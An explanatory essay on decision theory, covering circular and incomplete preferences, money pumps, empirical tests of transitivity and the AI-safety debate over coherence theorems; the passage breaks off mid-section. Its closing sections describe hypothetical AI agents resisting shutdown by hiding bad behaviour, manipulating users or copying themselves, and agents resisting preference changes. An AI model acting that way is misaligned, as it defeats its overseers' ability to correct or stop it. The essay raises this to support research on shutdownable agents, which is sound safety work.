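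If the coffee drinker has the same circular preferences however rich or poor she is, there is no limit to how much she can lose. The dealer can add more offers and price each one a penny above the next. With a hundred million offers, she pays $1 million at the start. In all these cases, rationality requires her to pay. The corresponding pump against an agent with incomplete preferences is weaker, because rationality only permits that agent to pay.

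### Two origins of the same cycle

Regenwetter and colleagues tell a story about a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places three times a week. Over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library two times out of three, the library over the coffee shop two times out of three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times out of three. Jim concludes that her preferences are circular. In fact she always picks whichever place is nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of the three days. With A, B and C for the three places, her choices are:

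| Ranking that day | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Monday) | A | B | A |
| B, C, A (Wednesday) | B | B | C |
| C, A, B (Friday) | A | C | C |

Her preferences follow a *mixture of orderings*, a model in which each choice follows a transitive ranking drawn at random from several. She is an inconsistent agent because no single ranking fits her choices over the whole term, even though her choices on each day are transitive.

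The adviser and the coffee drinker also fare differently against a dealer. If she went through the penny pump on a Monday, she would refuse the first swap. On a Wednesday she would stop at B, and on a Friday at C. She would never pay the penny within a single day, but a dealer who came back on different days could charge her for changing her mind.

Choice frequencies can sometimes distinguish the two kinds of agent. Take any one transitive ranking, and score 1 if it puts A over B, 1 if it puts B over C, and −1 if it puts A over C. If it puts A over B and B over C, transitivity requires it to put A over C as well, so the total is 1. If it does at most one of those two things, the total can't exceed 1 either. An average over rankings can't be higher than the highest of them, so for every mixture of orderings

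P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. The coffee drinker's choices give 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so she fails. The adviser's give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes, since 1 is the highest value allowed.

A person can also fail it without preferring in a circle. Another adviser in the story chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. The sum is 1.1, even though he looks like an ordinary person who ranks the options A, B, C and sometimes wavers. If he also chose by distance, he would have to pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

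Errors make the test less decisive. If the coffee drinker pressed the wrong button in a third of her choices, her frequencies would exactly match the adviser's. So an agent with circular preferences can pass the test, although failing it is still evidence against a mixture of orderings.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known search for stable circles is Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). It starts from a rule an employer might use: hire the more intelligent of two applicants, unless their scores are so close that the difference could be noise, in which case hire the more experienced one. The rule never changes, but it produces circles when small differences in intelligence add up to a large one.

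Tversky designed five gambles to bring out the same pattern.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He showed the chance of winning each gamble only as a black sector of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles would look about equally likely to win and people would choose by the prize. He expected them to notice the difference in the odds between a and e, and choose e. He screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who tended to choose this way. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering their answers.

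One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight students had circular preferences in the direction he had predicted, and he judged the result statistically significant for five. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants instead of gambles, and their preferences were circular in 31 per cent of the triples they judged. The employer's rule predicted 30 per cent, while the best-fitting transitive model predicted 20 per cent.

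Majority choices can rule out the single-utility noise model, in which the better option is always chosen more than half the time, but not a mixture of orderings, since Jim's adviser would fail Tversky's test too. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested Tversky's data against the triangle inequality. Five gambles give 20 such inequalities, which they tested jointly. The student above breaks several. For a, c and e, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1 by the equivalent of three choices in twenty, well within the range of chance. Of the eight students, only one failed by more than chance could easily explain.

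They then ran their own version with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. The first set was Tversky's, with the prizes raised to 2007 prices, the second had gambles with equal expected values, and the third had prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices failed the test, both from the same student. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce two or three failures.

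This shows that a mixture of orderings can account for most of the data, but not that people have such a mixture. One of Tversky's students explained afterwards that he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. This fixed rule produces circular preferences, yet his choices passed the triangle test.

### The argument over the test

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) shows that a person's choices can satisfy the triangle inequality even if her preferences are never transitive. Suppose she answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she has the opposite circle. Her frequencies give 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which satisfies the inequality, although her preferences were circular in every round. Birnbaum proposes examining the three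 answers within each round and estimating the rate of error by asking each question twice.

He also objected that Regenwetter and colleagues treat every choice as an independent draw. For 15 of the 18 students in their own data, rounds close together resembled each other more than rounds far apart, which suggests that people's preferences drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered that Birnbaum's later tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and give results that don't repeat within the same person.

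The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Birnbaum calls the evidence for circles underwhelming, and he and a colleague estimated that only about 1 per cent of 327 people had a true circle among three gambles like Tversky's. He found one student in the Regenwetter data who showed the same circle of four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds, but he acknowledges that this may be a coincidence, because a circle could have turned up in any of five sets of four gambles.

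More recent work is more favourable to Tversky. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed his data and four later studies that used his gambles. Summarising earlier Bayesian analyses of the later studies, they report strong evidence against a mixture of orderings for about a quarter of the participants. Some of the people in these samples, like Tversky's, had been screened for circular choices, and all of them faced gambles designed to produce circles. So a minority of people probably do have stable circular preferences among options of this kind, but the figure doesn't show how often such preferences occur elsewhere. Anyone who finds a cycle in repeated choices, including those of language models, has to work out whether it comes from a stable circular preference or a mixture of orderings.

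### Regret theory

For Tversky, circles are a side effect of a shortcut. In regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, they follow from what the agent cares about. The agent compares what it would get from one option with what it would have got from the other if events had turned out the same way, and large differences count for more than their share. It prefers A to B if and only if

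Σ pₛ Q(u(aₛ) − u(bₛ)) > 0,

where pₛ is the probability of state s, and aₛ and bₛ are what A and B pay in that state. Q treats gains and losses alike, so Q(−x) = −Q(x), but doubling the difference more than doubles Q. If Q(x) were just x, the rule would be expected utility.

Consider three bets on the roll of a die:

| Die shows | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $0 | $10 | $20 |
| 3 or 4 | $10 | $20 | $0 |
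| 5 or 6 | $20 | $0 | $10 |

Suppose utility equals dollars, and Q squares each difference and keeps its sign. Compared with B, A is $10 worse in two of the three rows and $20 better in the other. The total is −100 − 100 + 400 = 200, so the agent prefers A to B. By the same calculation, it prefers B to C and C to A. Before the die is rolled, it will therefore pay a penny for each swap around the circle, like the coffee drinker.

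Besides breaking transitivity, this agent has preferences between bets that are the same lottery in von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework. Each bet gives a one-in-three chance each of $0, $10 and $20, so the agent ought to be indifferent between all three. If we raise B's $10 prize to $11, B becomes a strictly better lottery than A, but the agent still prefers A.

Loomes and Sugden argued that a person who feels regret isn't irrational to take it into account. Gustafsson discusses a similar case, in which a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down the mountains would make him a coward. Gustafsson allows him to count cowardice as part of the outcome, so that staying at home is a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering, and the circle disappears. Regret could count in the same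 way if the agent will really feel it. If the agent feels nothing and just gives extra weight to prizes it passed up, the circle remains.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden looked for such circles in experiments and found that people showed the predicted circle more often than its reverse. Error alone might be expected to produce the two about equally often. Regenwetter and colleagues tested 107 sets of pooled answers, including those from these experiments, against the triangle inequality, and only four sets violated it significantly. But pooling many people's answers could hide a small minority whose preferences run in a circle. In 2010 Birnbaum and Schmidt reported that researchers still had not agreed whether any situation systematically produces such circles.

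### Whether the agent has a reason to change

The coffee drinker can make her preferences transitive by reversing any one of the three. Reversing C over A leaves the ranking A, B, C, reversing A over B leaves B, C, A, and reversing B over C leaves C, A, B. niplav's method of smallest repairs treats these three repairs as tied.

The argument for changing her preferences is that the penny pump leaves her with A less a penny, which she likes less than A. A sceptic can reply that she got there by three trades, each of which she saw as an improvement, and ask why the one comparison should count against all three. The difficulty with this defence is that a chain of improvements adds up to an improvement only if "better than" is transitive, and her preferences are not transitive. Her preference for A over A less a penny is direct, so it doesn't depend on transitivity.

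That preference alone doesn't settle the matter, as we can see from a case where she may change her preferences just before the pump that charges its fee first.

| What she does beforehand | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Keeps the circle | A less a penny |
| Adopts the ranking A, B, C | A |
| Adopts the ranking C, A, B | C |
| Adopts the ranking B, C, A | B |

By her present preferences, adopting the ranking A, B, C is better than keeping the circle, because it saves her the penny. Adopting C, A, B is better than that, because she prefers C to A, and adopting B, C, A is better still, because she prefers B to C. But she prefers A minus a penny to B, so she prefers keeping the circle to adopting B, C, A, which means her preferences about reform also run in a circle.

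Gustafsson uses a rule for choosing from a list like this. It excludes an option X if the agent prefers some other option Y to X and to everything she prefers X to. If she keeps her circular preferences, she ends up with A less a penny. She prefers that only to B, and she prefers A to both, so the rule excludes keeping the circle and allows all three reforms. If she accepts the rule, she has a reason to reform but no reason to choose one reform over another. She might not accept it, though, and the reason applies only if she expects to face the money pump.

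Tversky doubted, for a similar reason, that circular choices are necessarily irrational. Comparing complicated options fully is hard, and a rule that ignores small differences may serve a person well as long as nobody designs the options to exploit it, as Tversky had done. Gustafsson replies that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whether they're lucky enough never to meet a dealer. But he also says his argument isn't meant to show that circular preferences are likely to be harmful, so he and Tversky are partly answering different questions.

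Circular preferences can do harm even without a dealer who charges fees. If a committee with the coffee drinker's preferences compares two candidates and then compares the one it prefers with the third, the last candidate to enter always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the winner. Tversky also describes a man who means to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, a radio, power brakes and so on, because each costs little next to the price of the car, until the total reaches $2,593. He then finds that he would rather have the simple car than spend $504 on extras. If he makes that comparison before he signs, he can avoid the most expensive mistake without changing any of his preferences, but he still can't use them to decide how many extras to buy.

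## An agent that cannot rank some of its options

Kay, who ranks neither a beach holiday with her children nor a painting course above the other, breaks completeness and no other axiom. Suppose she judges holidays on two scales, one for time with her children and one for her painting:

| Holiday | Children | Painting |
|---|---|---|
| A: seven days at the beach | 10 | 1 |
| A−: six days at the beach | 9 | 0 |
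| B: the painting course | 0 | 10 |

The seventh day adds 1 to each value because she plays with the children in the morning and sketches in the afternoon. She prefers one holiday to another if it is at least as good on both scales and better on at least one. She therefore prefers A to A−, but she can't rank B against either.

Kay has no preference between A− and B, and adding the seventh day doesn't give her one. This is the *small-improvement test*, and it shows that she has a preferential gap. If she were indifferent between A− and B, transitivity would require her to prefer the beach once the seventh day was added, because anything better than A− would also be better than B.

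The improvement has to be small, because a large one can settle the choice even when there is a gap. If the beach holiday came with enough lessons to raise its painting value to 10, Kay would prefer it to the course, and an observer who tried only that might conclude that she had been indifferent. One improvement that fails to settle the choice is enough to prove a gap, but an observer could prove indifference only by showing that every improvement, however small, would settle it. Kay's choice between the two original options proves neither, since she might flip a coin in both cases.

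### Several utilities instead of one

The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness is hard to accept "even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He showed that a single utility function can still agree with every preference that an agent with incomplete preferences does have. The sum of Kay's two values is such a function, since it gives 11 to A and 9 to A−. But it gives 10 to B, so the sum doesn't show that Kay can't rank B against the other two.

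Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences exactly. If the agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if E(u, L) ≥ E(u, M) for every u in U,

where E(u, L) is the expected utility of L according to u. If U has only one member, this is ordinary expected utility. Kay's set has two. A coin flip between A and B has expected values of 5 and 5.5, and a coin flip between A− and B has 4.5 and 5. She prefers the first coin flip, as independence requires, because both functions favour it.

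What Kay lacks is an exchange rate between her scales. Suppose she gave her children a weight of w and her painting a weight of 1 − w, and ranked holidays by the weighted sum. She would then prefer A to B if w were above 9/19 (about 0.47), and A− to B if w were above 10/19 (about 0.53). Leaving ties aside, she could complete her preferences in three ways:

| Weight on children | Ranking, best first |
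|---|---|
| Below 0.47 | B, A, A− |
| Between 0.47 and 0.53 | A, B, A− |
| Above 0.53 | A, A−, B |

All three rankings share only the preference for A over A−, which is Kay's only preference. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) extends this kind of representation to agents that are unsure of their probabilities as well as their values. Such an agent has a convex set of expected utilities, meaning one that includes every weighted average of its members.

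### The pump from A to B to A−

A set of utilities describes what Kay prefers, but not what she does when the utilities rank two options differently. Suppose she has booked A, and a dealer offers to swap it for B. If she accepts, the dealer offers to swap B for A−.

```
Holds A
 ├─ keeps A ───────────────> A   (10, 1)
 └─ swaps A for B
      ├─ keeps B ──────────> B   (0, 10)
      └─ swaps B for A− ───> A−  (9, 0)
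```

She has no preference against either swap, so she may make both and end up with A−, although she could have kept A. If she flips a coin whenever she has no preference, this will happen one time in four. Her preferences allow this loss, whereas the coffee drinker's circular preferences forced one.

The loss can go beyond one day. Suppose the dealer charges a fee for each round trip, and the fee takes 1 off both scales, whichever holiday she holds. After any number of rounds, she still can't rank what is left of the beach holiday against what is left of the course. If she accepts every swap she has no preference against, there is no limit to how much she can lose.

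Planning doesn't necessarily help. A naive Kay initially rules out the plan that leads to A−, because A is better, and she may decide to swap A for B and keep B. But once she holds B, she reconsiders. A is no longer available, and A− isn't worse than B, so she may swap again. A sophisticated Kay might foresee that she will flip a coin between B and A−. That coin flip has expected values of 4.5 and 5, which she can't rank against A, so she may still make the first swap.

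### A rule about options already turned down

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that stops the pump: never choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Kay may swap A for B, but she has then turned down A, so she must refuse A− and keep B. She has no preference between B and A−, so she can follow the rule without acting against a preference, whereas a resolute coffee drinker can escape her pump only by refusing a cup she prefers.

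Thornley argues that this is always so if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it predicts its own later choices. Suppose Kay has turned down X, and the rule now excludes Y and leaves only Z. The rule excludes Y because she prefers X to Y. This is a problem only if she also prefers Y to Z, in which case, by transitivity, she prefers X to Z. Everything she could get after turning down X would then be worse than X, and she would have foreseen that and taken X.

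Kay could also protect herself by keeping whatever she has unless she prefers the offer. But suppose she starts with A−, and the dealer offers B, and will offer A only if she accepts B. She would refuse B and never be offered A. If she looks ahead, she can rule out keeping A−, because it is worse than accepting both offers and ending up with A.

| How Kay chooses | Has A; offers are B, then A− | Has A−; offers are B, then A |
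|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin when she has no preference | A, B or A− | A, B or A− |
| Keeps what she has unless she prefers the offer | A | A− |
| Plans ahead and remembers what she turned down | A or B | A or B |

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns the approach in the last row into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The rule builds on one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). An agent following Bradley's rule discards every option that is worse than another, and then discards anything it considers exactly as good as a discarded option. The second step changes nothing if the agent's preferences are transitive. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and also forbids the agent from following a surviving plan that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

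Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never follows a plan that is worse than another available plan. The result requires several conditions:

- The agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Bradley calls such preferences Suzumura consistent, and they need not be transitive.
- The preferences stay the same throughout.
- The agent knows its decision tree, including the probabilities of any chance events.
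- If there are chance events, a naive chooser's plans for what to do after an event must not affect the event's probability. A sophisticated chooser doesn't need this condition, but when it has no preference between some options, it has to work out the rest of the problem separately for each of them.

A resolute chooser automatically meets the standard, because it picks an acceptable plan at the start and keeps to it. A sophisticated chooser needs the condition about the past. Petersen shows that with Bradley's rule alone, a sophisticated chooser can still end up with less than it could have had.

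An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming can still miss out on a better option. If Kay has A− and doesn't realise that she could later exchange B for A, she may refuse B. But with the same information, someone with complete preferences who ranked A first, A− second and B last would certainly refuse B, so the problem is the missing information.

The careful Kay is safe, but her choices depend on offers that are no longer open. Suppose she has B and a dealer offers her A−. She must refuse if she gave up A to get B, but she may accept if she started with B. She can't follow the rule if she forgets what she has turned down, and nobody can predict her choices from the current offer alone.

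Gustafsson replies to Thornley that Kay has no reason to exclude A− at the second offer, since A is then unavailable and A− is not worse than B. He says this objection isn't about memory. He regards the rule as a form of resolute choice, which he rejects because it violates decision-tree separability. He adds that the wish to avoid money pumps can't justify the rule by itself, since Kay could avoid them equally well by completing her preferences.

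To do that, though, Kay would have to adopt an exchange rate between her children and her painting that she has no reason to accept, whereas the rule lets her keep her values as they are. The deeper disagreement is over whether an option she no longer has can still give her a reason to choose one way or another. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an online critique of Gustafsson's book, rejects separability for agents that settle on a policy in advance and stick to it. Thornley, unlike Gustafsson, is asking what advanced AI systems will do, and a system could follow the rule even if rationality didn't require it to.

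### Whether there are coherence theorems

That question comes from an argument in AI safety. For about fifteen years, writers in the field cited "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose strategies that are worse than others available to it. They reasoned that advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies and therefore maximise expected utility. Many expected such systems to seek power and resist shutdown.

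Thornley claimed in 2023 that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show which preferences a utility function can represent, but they don't cover bad strategies. Dutch book theorems are about sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The closest candidate is the Complete Class Theorem. It shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. (A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some.) But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

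That leaves money pumps, which Thornley doesn't count as theorems because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Completeness matters here because an agent with incomplete preferences isn't an expected-utility maximiser, and because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms assume completeness.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long used arguments of this kind, replied that Thornley was confusing representation theorems with coherence theorems, and offered to supply the missing steps. He said that the penny pump establishes transitivity, and that if an agent can't compare two goods, a dealer can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a circle, because the agent has no preference against the swap. He argued that adding these steps to the Complete Class Theorem produces a coherence theorem.

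Thornley answered that the penny pump rules out only cycles, which is less than transitivity requires. He added that an agent following his rule would refuse the swap that completes the cycle. Kay, for example, refuses to swap B for A− after giving up A. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case in which an agent acts incoherently without being dominated, and compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley replied that a rock is a poor comparison because we can describe it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. He said his own agent can be as powerful as one likes and still have gaps in its preferences.

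Thornley is right on the narrow point, because none of the theorems he lists proves what people claimed it did. But he accepted a commenter's point that, in place of completeness, his agent needs advance knowledge of the offers, foresight and adherence to a policy. He also agreed that someone who built the most powerful agent they could, without understanding much about how it worked, might well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He denies, however, that money pumps would push an agent that started with gaps in its preferences to close them.

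### A committee that can sign contracts

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) had earlier defended incomplete preferences by describing the agent as a committee. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee makes a swap only if no member objects. If one member cares about Kay's children and the other about her painting, the first will veto a swap from A to B, and the second will veto a swap from B to A or A−. The committee keeps whatever it has, so nobody can money-pump it. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options, and suggested that human behaviour might come from something similar.

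His main example was a financial market. A market as a whole need not have a utility function, because what it will trade depends on how wealth is divided among the traders, which depends on past trades. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* sets out the objection that led him to change his mind. A system that vetoes every questionable trade avoids sure losses, but it can also pass up sure gains, which competent traders would want to avoid.

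Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that a committee can collect those gains by agreeing in advance to complete its preferences. Their example is two people choosing pizza toppings, but the idea also applies to Kay's committee. Suppose the committee is equally likely to have A− and be offered B, or to have B and be offered A. With vetoes it refuses both offers, and the members get average values of 4.5 and 5. If both members promise beforehand not to use their vetoes, it accepts both offers, and the averages rise to 5 and 5.5. Both members gain because the committee still gets B half the time, but gets A rather than A− the other half.

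If the two situations aren't equally likely, the members can randomise. Suppose the committee has A− two times in three. Dropping both vetoes would reduce the average on the children's scale from 6 to 3.3, so the member who cares about the children would refuse. But if she gives up her veto only half the time, A−, B and A each become equally likely. The average then rises from 6 to 6.3 on the children's scale and from 3.3 to 3.7 on the other scale, so both members gain again.

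Wentworth and Lorell claim that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If there is no such trio, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. They conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to keep signing contracts until they become utility maximisers. They present the argument as informal and acknowledge that its committee members are oddly short-sighted, since the members think ahead when they sign contracts but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the members agree on how likely each offer is.

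In comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the gains come from replacing a bad rule of choice. An agent without vetoes that considers all its plans in advance can get the same gains without a contract. Kay has four plans in the case where the two situations are equally likely:

| If she has A− and the offer is B | If she has B and the offer is A | Average values | Complete ranking that gives the same choices |
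|---|---|---|---|
| keeps A− | keeps B | 4.5 and 5 | none |
| takes B | takes A | 5 and 5.5 | A, B, A− |
| keeps A− | takes A | 9.5 and 0.5 | A, A−, B |
| takes B | keeps B | 0 and 10 | B, A, A− |

The first plan, the committee's, is worse than the second on both scales, so Kay rules it out. She can't rank the other three against one another, and she may follow any of them.

Thornley adds that missed gains don't put pressure on an agent to change. If it knows about a series of offers, it can plan for them, and if it doesn't know, it never learns what it missed. The contract argument still applies when someone with foresight designs an agent that lacks foresight, as a developer or a training process might. But a designer could also decide to leave the gaps in the agent's preferences, and completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between A and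 B. Either choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved A, or choosing A would lead to an offer of an improved B, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Whatever the agent's preference between A and B, it misses an improvement half the time.

Wentworth replied that real agents can look ahead without knowing which trades will come up. Thornley answered by treating each choice as a lottery over what might follow. Suppose Kay has A−, and if she takes B, she has a 50 per cent chance of being able to exchange it for A. Taking B and then exchanging it for A if she can gives average values of 5 and 5.5. She can't rank these against A−'s 9 and 0, so she may keep A−.

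Another commenter thought that keeping A− would still be a mistake, because taking B leads either to A, which is better, or to B, which is no worse. Thornley replied that a principle like this leads to circular preferences. Three bets on a die show why:

| Die shows | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A− | B |
| 3 or 4 | B | A | A− |
| 5 or 6 | A− | B | A |

X gives Kay a better result than Y in the first row, and she can't rank their results in the other two rows. By the commenter's principle, she should prefer X to Y. For the same reason, she should prefer Y to Z and Z to X, although each bet gives her the same chances of the same three holidays.

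### Whether the rule fills the gap

The commenter eventually agreed that nobody can pump an agent that follows Thornley's rule, but thought that such an agent would behave just like one with complete preferences. The table of plans partly supports this. Each plan that Kay may follow matches one of the three complete rankings, and she excludes the only plan that matches none. Once she has given up A for B, she also refuses A−, just as she would if she had come to prefer B.

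The commenter counts an agent's preferences as complete if some utility function could have produced the one series of choices it actually makes, while Thornley requires the same function to account for what the agent would do in other situations too. An agent following Thornley's rule may refuse to pay anything to exchange A for B, B for A, or A for a slightly improved B. No agent with complete preferences would refuse all three, because refusing the first two at any price would mean it was indifferent between A and B, and it would then pay something for the improved B.

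However, Thornley's agent can be hard to distinguish from an inconsistent one. If Kay picks a permitted plan at random each summer, her choices will look like those of someone with a mixture of orderings, who draws a complete ranking at random each summer. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to find out whether she would pay to get the holiday she picks, as with framing effects.

Another commenter suspected that the rule completes an agent's preferences over time, because each choice limits the later ones. Thornley agreed that the limits accumulate, but said they would add up to a complete ranking only after the agent had chosen among a very wide range of options, which might never happen. Petersen says that the rule doesn't complete the agent's preferences at all if the agent knows its decision tree. For example, suppose a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards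 the hay. We can now predict where it will end up, but only because it has chosen a plan. Both plans were acceptable when it chose, and its preferences haven't changed.

Options that the agent never imagined are harder to deal with, because it may have to reject one of them for being worse than something it gave up earlier. Petersen proves a limit on how much this can restrict the agent's choices. Suppose we can sort the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. Kay's holidays form two classes, one with A and A− and the other with B, so she remains free to choose between A and B. But the proof doesn't cover her once she learns of a holiday worth 10 on both scales. She can compare it with both A and B, which she can't compare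 with each other, so her options can no longer be sorted into such classes.

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the completion to the moment when the agent picks its plan. He argued that someone who wants to predict or control an AI system cares about how it behaves from then on, not which other plans were acceptable at the start. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reliably predict the next. If Kay picks B when she could have had A or A−, that doesn't show that she prefers B to A, and she might pick A if someone offered her the same three holidays again. Wentworth is therefore right about what Kay will do within a plan she has already chosen, but, as Petersen says, nobody can infer from it what she will do when she makes a new one.

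Thornley also concedes that an agent has little reason to protect its gaps. Agents usually have a reason to resist changes to their preferences, because the changes would lead them to choose things that they now consider worse. But if Kay came to prefer A to B, she would choose A over B, and she has no objection to that now. In his comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley called this a serious limitation, because his plan for AI agents that don't resist being shut down depends on the gaps lasting. He mentioned a possible answer from Tim L. Williamson, who argues that an agent will often want to keep its gaps because closing one could lead it to choose badly between other options, but he wasn't convinced by the short version of that argument.

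### A lottery that is better than its outcomes

Gaps cause a further problem when lotteries are involved. Suppose Kay can also go to a family art camp, C, which is worth 4 on both scales. She can't rank it against A or B. But a coin flip between A and B has expected values of 5 and 5.5, so it is better than the camp on both scales. She therefore prefers the coin flip to C, although she doesn't prefer either A or B to C.

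Lederman proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that rules this out. It requires that an agent who prefers lottery L to lottery M also prefer some possible outcome of L to some possible outcome of M. The axiom is hard to dispute for complete preferences, because there it implies only that L can't be better than M if every outcome of M is at least as good as every outcome of L. In Kay's case, the argument is that she will go on one of the two holidays however the coin lands, and she prefers neither of them to the camp.

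One might blame the way she averages her values, but Lederman shows that the conflict arises even without that assumption. He considers a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but can't rank some trades of one for the other. In the notation he uses, (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges, and (0, 0) means no change. Assume only that the consumer is neutral about risk when a single fruit is at stake, so that an equal chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as no change, and likewise for oranges. The proof then goes as follows:

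1. By independence, a lottery with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is exactly as good as (0, 0).
2. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each replacement is an improvement, so by independence the new lottery is better than (0, 0).
3. Pair up the outcomes of the new lottery. Equal chances of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) differ only in apples, so together they are as good as (−2, 4). Equal chances of (4, 0) and (4, −4) are as good as (4, −2).
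4. By independence again, a coin flip between (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is better than (0, 0).

If the consumer can't rank either of those trades against no change, this violates Negative Dominance. Lederman proves that the conflict remains even if the consumer is averse to risk or can rank many other trades between the fruits. The conflict depends on the consumer being unable to rank two trades against no change even though something halfway between them is better than no change. Lederman considers this natural for anyone who finds it hard to give up apples for oranges and equally hard to give up oranges for apples.

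So an agent with gaps of this kind has to give up either independence or Negative Dominance. An agent whose preferences are represented by a set of utilities gives up Negative Dominance. Lederman would rather weaken independence and constructs a consistent theory that does so.

A related dispute concerns two tickets. One gives Kay A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, and the other gives her B on heads and A− on tails. Both give her an even chance of B, but the first pairs it with an even chance of A rather than of A−, a worse holiday. Whichever way the coin lands, though, she can't rank the two tickets' outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the first ticket. The opposing view is that she may have no preference, because she is certain not to end up with something worse than the other ticket would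 have given her. Lederman's axiom allows her to prefer the first ticket, since A is better than A−.

Either way of resolving Lederman's conflict causes a problem when Kay faces a series of choices. If she keeps independence, she will pay a small fee to exchange the camp for the coin flip. Once the coin has landed, she doesn't prefer her holiday to the camp, so she may exchange it and end up with the camp again, having lost the fee. Thornley's rule prevents this too, because she has already turned down the chance to have the camp without paying the fee.

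If she keeps Negative Dominance instead, she need not pay for the coin flip, but she may miss a gain. Suppose she makes the same choice every year for a hundred years, and the values of her holidays can be added together. Always going to the camp would give her a total of 400 on each scale, while always flipping the coin would give her a higher total on both scales about 97 per cent of the time. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer a hundred coin flips to a hundred camps, because most of the possible totals are better. But if she considers each year separately, she never has a reason to choose the coin flip.

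## Agents trained to have no preference about when they are shut down

Kay has gaps in her preferences because of what she values. A developer could also put gaps into an AI agent's preferences on purpose. Thornley (2025) proposes this in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* as a way to stop agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that can browse the web, run code or move a robot's limbs may work out that it would achieve more if it kept running. It could then try to avoid shutdown by hiding its bad behaviour, manipulating its users or copying itself to another server.

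Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from its first step until it shuts down, and its length is the number of steps. An agent that collects coins, for example, should prefer a short run with two coins to a short run with one, and a long run with four coins to a long run with three. But it should have no preference between any short run and any long run, however many coins each contains. Kay, by contrast, would choose the beach if it came with enough painting lessons. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers one option to another if it would choose it every time, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

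A more obvious approach is to make the agent averse to resisting shutdown, or to make it put shutdown instructions above every other goal. Thornley expects such an aversion to be hard to teach, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by doing good work. By contrast, a training program can simply record the length of a run.

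### Why indifference would not do

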